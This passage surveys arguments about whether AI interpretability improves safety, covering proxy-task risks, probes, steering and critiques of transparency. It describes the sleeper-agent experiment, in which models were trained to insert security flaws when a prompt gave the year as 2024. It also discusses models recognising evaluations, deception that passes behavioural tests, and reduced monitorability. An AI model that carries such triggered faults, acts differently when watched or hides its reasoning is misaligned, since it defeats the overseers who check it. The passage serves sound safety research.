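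*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) supports this approach with Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which may change how it behaves. In that work, simple steering of the model's activations worked better than complex methods.

But a method can improve on a proxy task without getting better at the real one. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a response that broadly supports the change of direction, identifies this as the main risk of the change. For example, researchers might train a detector on lies they instructed a model to tell, and find that it misses lies the model tells for other reasons. One commenter on the DeepMind post objected to choosing research by its expected use at all, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change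 the world.

Gao and Nanda agree that nobody fully understands a modern language model. They disagree mostly about whether full understanding is likely enough to justify the effort. Nanda's approach has produced more results where researchers already know which fault to look for, but Gao's, if it worked, would be more useful against a fault that nobody has thought of. Neither approach has been shown to cover enough of a large model to rule out dangerous errors.

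The computation required is one of the obstacles. According to Barez and colleagues, training one of the tools used for circuit tracing can take thousands of hours of processor time for a model with 9 billion weights, and the most powerful models are far larger.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further than Nanda in a 2025 article, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that neural networks are complex systems, and that people cannot usefully explain their behaviour by breaking them into small mechanisms. A weather forecaster, for instance, works with temperature and pressure, not individual air molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott preferred to study how a network represents a whole concept, such as honesty, across many units.

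This argument is compatible with looking inside networks, since their preferred method also reads and changes activations. Wang and colleagues likewise reduced emergent misalignment by steering a model away from a few broad features, without tracing every step of the computation. But unlike weather forecasters, who can check their predictions every day, inspectors looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour may have few chances to check whether they were right.

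### What reading adds to testing

Many interpretability researchers assume that understanding how models work makes them safer, an assumption Barez and colleagues call "largely untested".

Proponents of transparency have good reasons for wanting more than behavioural tests. A model may have seen the test questions during training, or may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Amodei compares looking for deception through a model's behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, because the answer may be informative but is not reliable.

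Barez and colleagues' strongest example is the "sleeper agent" experiment. Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A developer who tested such a model only with prompts set in 2023 would see nothing wrong. Standard safety training, including training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, did not remove the fault.

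In follow-up work, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that linear probes could predict from the model's activations whether it was about to misbehave. Given one prompt that triggered the fault and one that did not, a probe would rank them correctly more than 99% of the time. This shows that activations can reveal a fault that ordinary tests miss. But researchers had planted this fault and knew about it, so the result is weaker evidence that a probe would find a fault that arose by accident.

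Other comparisons are less favourable. Barez and colleagues report a study in which AI agents investigated other models, and current tools for reading activations gave no clear advantage over asking the models questions and observing their answers. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did.

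Orgad and colleagues report growing concern that much interpretability research "has not translated into practical impact". They call a finding actionable if it leads someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough.

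Orgad and colleagues describe some successes. In one robotics study, researchers estimated how each training example affected the robot's behaviour, removed the harmful examples, and achieved the best results to date with 33% of the original data. In another case, a mechanism that researchers had discovered inside language models influenced the design of Mamba, a newer type of network. Orgad and colleagues admit that such cases are a small part of the literature. They blame the way the field judges research more than a lack of methods, and want researchers to compare their methods with simpler alternatives such as prompting.

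### The web agent's invalid actions

Aghzal and colleagues' study of web agents is useful because it tested several methods on a fault that nobody had planted, a language model's tendency to choose actions that were not on the list it had been given. Steering with a probe corrected most of these errors, but changing particular components corrected few.

Even the best combination of component changes spoiled 2.4% of the valid actions. Another combination, which also strengthened the attention heads in a later layer, did far more harm than good. The dataset's mix of actions makes it possible to compare the effects per 100 actions:

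| Change to the model | Invalid actions corrected | Valid actions spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with a probe | 28 | 5 |
| Best combination of components | 3 | 2 |
| Combination with a later layer added | 2 | 19 |

A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text didn't explain the errors either. The features that differed most between valid and invalid actions mostly promoted words unrelated to the fault.

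Aghzal and colleagues also had trouble making controlled comparisons. They wanted to change one thing in a prompt and see whether a valid choice became invalid, so they removed the model's chosen action from the list. The model then chose an invalid action in only 38% of cases. After a single step, the original and altered runs had diverged too far to compare.

These results favour Nanda's approach over the search for particular mechanisms, at least with current tools. Even the successful probe may add little in practice, because an ordinary program could have caught every invalid action by comparing the model's choice with the list. But the probe can give an earlier warning.

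The evidence against practical usefulness is also less independent than it may appear. Mor Geva co-wrote Orgad and colleagues' paper, Barez and colleagues' survey and the web-agent study, and Fazl Barez and Ziyu Yao each co-wrote two of the three. Interpretability researchers wrote all three, which makes the criticism more credible but means they are not three separate assessments.

### Whether people need to read a system at all

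Maya Krishnan argued in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. They can often achieve those aims in other ways. In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's mortgage example, comparing equally qualified applicants was enough to expose the discrimination.

The bank might still need to read the program to find out why it discriminates. If it found that the program penalises people from poor areas, it could remove addresses from the application. But it could also try different changes without reading the program, and repeat the test after each one. Krishnan's argument is strongest when people can state the aim precisely and measure whether they have achieved it. It is weaker for deception, because a deceptive model may pass the test.

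Barez and colleagues similarly suggest that developers might not need to understand a system's mechanisms if they could guarantee its safety without doing so. Barez and colleagues think better training may eventually make inspecting these mechanisms less necessary, but that for now inspection can still help to diagnose failures that tests miss.

John Zerilli and colleagues also object in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that people hold algorithms to a higher standard than they hold one another. A judge has to give reasons for a sentence, but not an account of what happened in the judge's neurons, and those reasons may leave out prejudices the judge is unaware of. They argue that an algorithm's decisions should likewise have to be explained with the kind of reasons people give each other, not a full account of its internal workings.

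This is a fair objection to demanding complete transparency before anyone uses an AI system, but there are reasons to ask more of a model than of a judge. A company can run many copies of one model, so a single fault may affect far more decisions than one judge's prejudice would. People also have much more experience of how other people go wrong than of how neural networks do. Belrose and Pope's point about access matters here too, because a developer can examine every weight in a model, which nobody can do with the connections in a judge's brain.

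### False confidence and training pressure

A partial inspection of a model can be worse than none if people mistake it for a complete one. Barez and colleagues imagine inspectors who examine 30% of a model's computation and report finding no mechanism for deception, even though one could be in the other 70%.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have a dangerous fault, and inspectors recognise every fault in the part they examine. If they examine 30% of each model and a fault is equally likely to be anywhere, they will find about 30 of the 100 faults. The other 70 faulty models will be among the 970 that pass, so a model that passes still has a 7.2% chance of being dangerous, down from 10% before inspection. If the inspectors examine 90% of each model, the chance falls to 1.1%.

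Real inspectors can't do this calculation with much confidence, because nobody knows how to measure what share of a model's computation an inspector has examined. They may also look at a fault and not recognise it. Barez and colleagues describe a team that checks the 1,000 features most closely related to malicious behaviour and finds nothing wrong. A feature with a harmless label could still contribute to deception, and the team would not have checked it.

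Tools that worked during development can also fail without producing an error, as when a steering vector stops controlling a model on new kinds of input. Barez and colleagues recommend that inspectors state exactly what they examined and combine their readings with behavioural tests. Inspectors might report, for example, that they found no deceptive mechanism among the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores, rather than that the model contains none.

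Training can also make a model's activations or written reasoning less informative to inspectors. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the monitorability of its model GPT-6 Astra had decreased.
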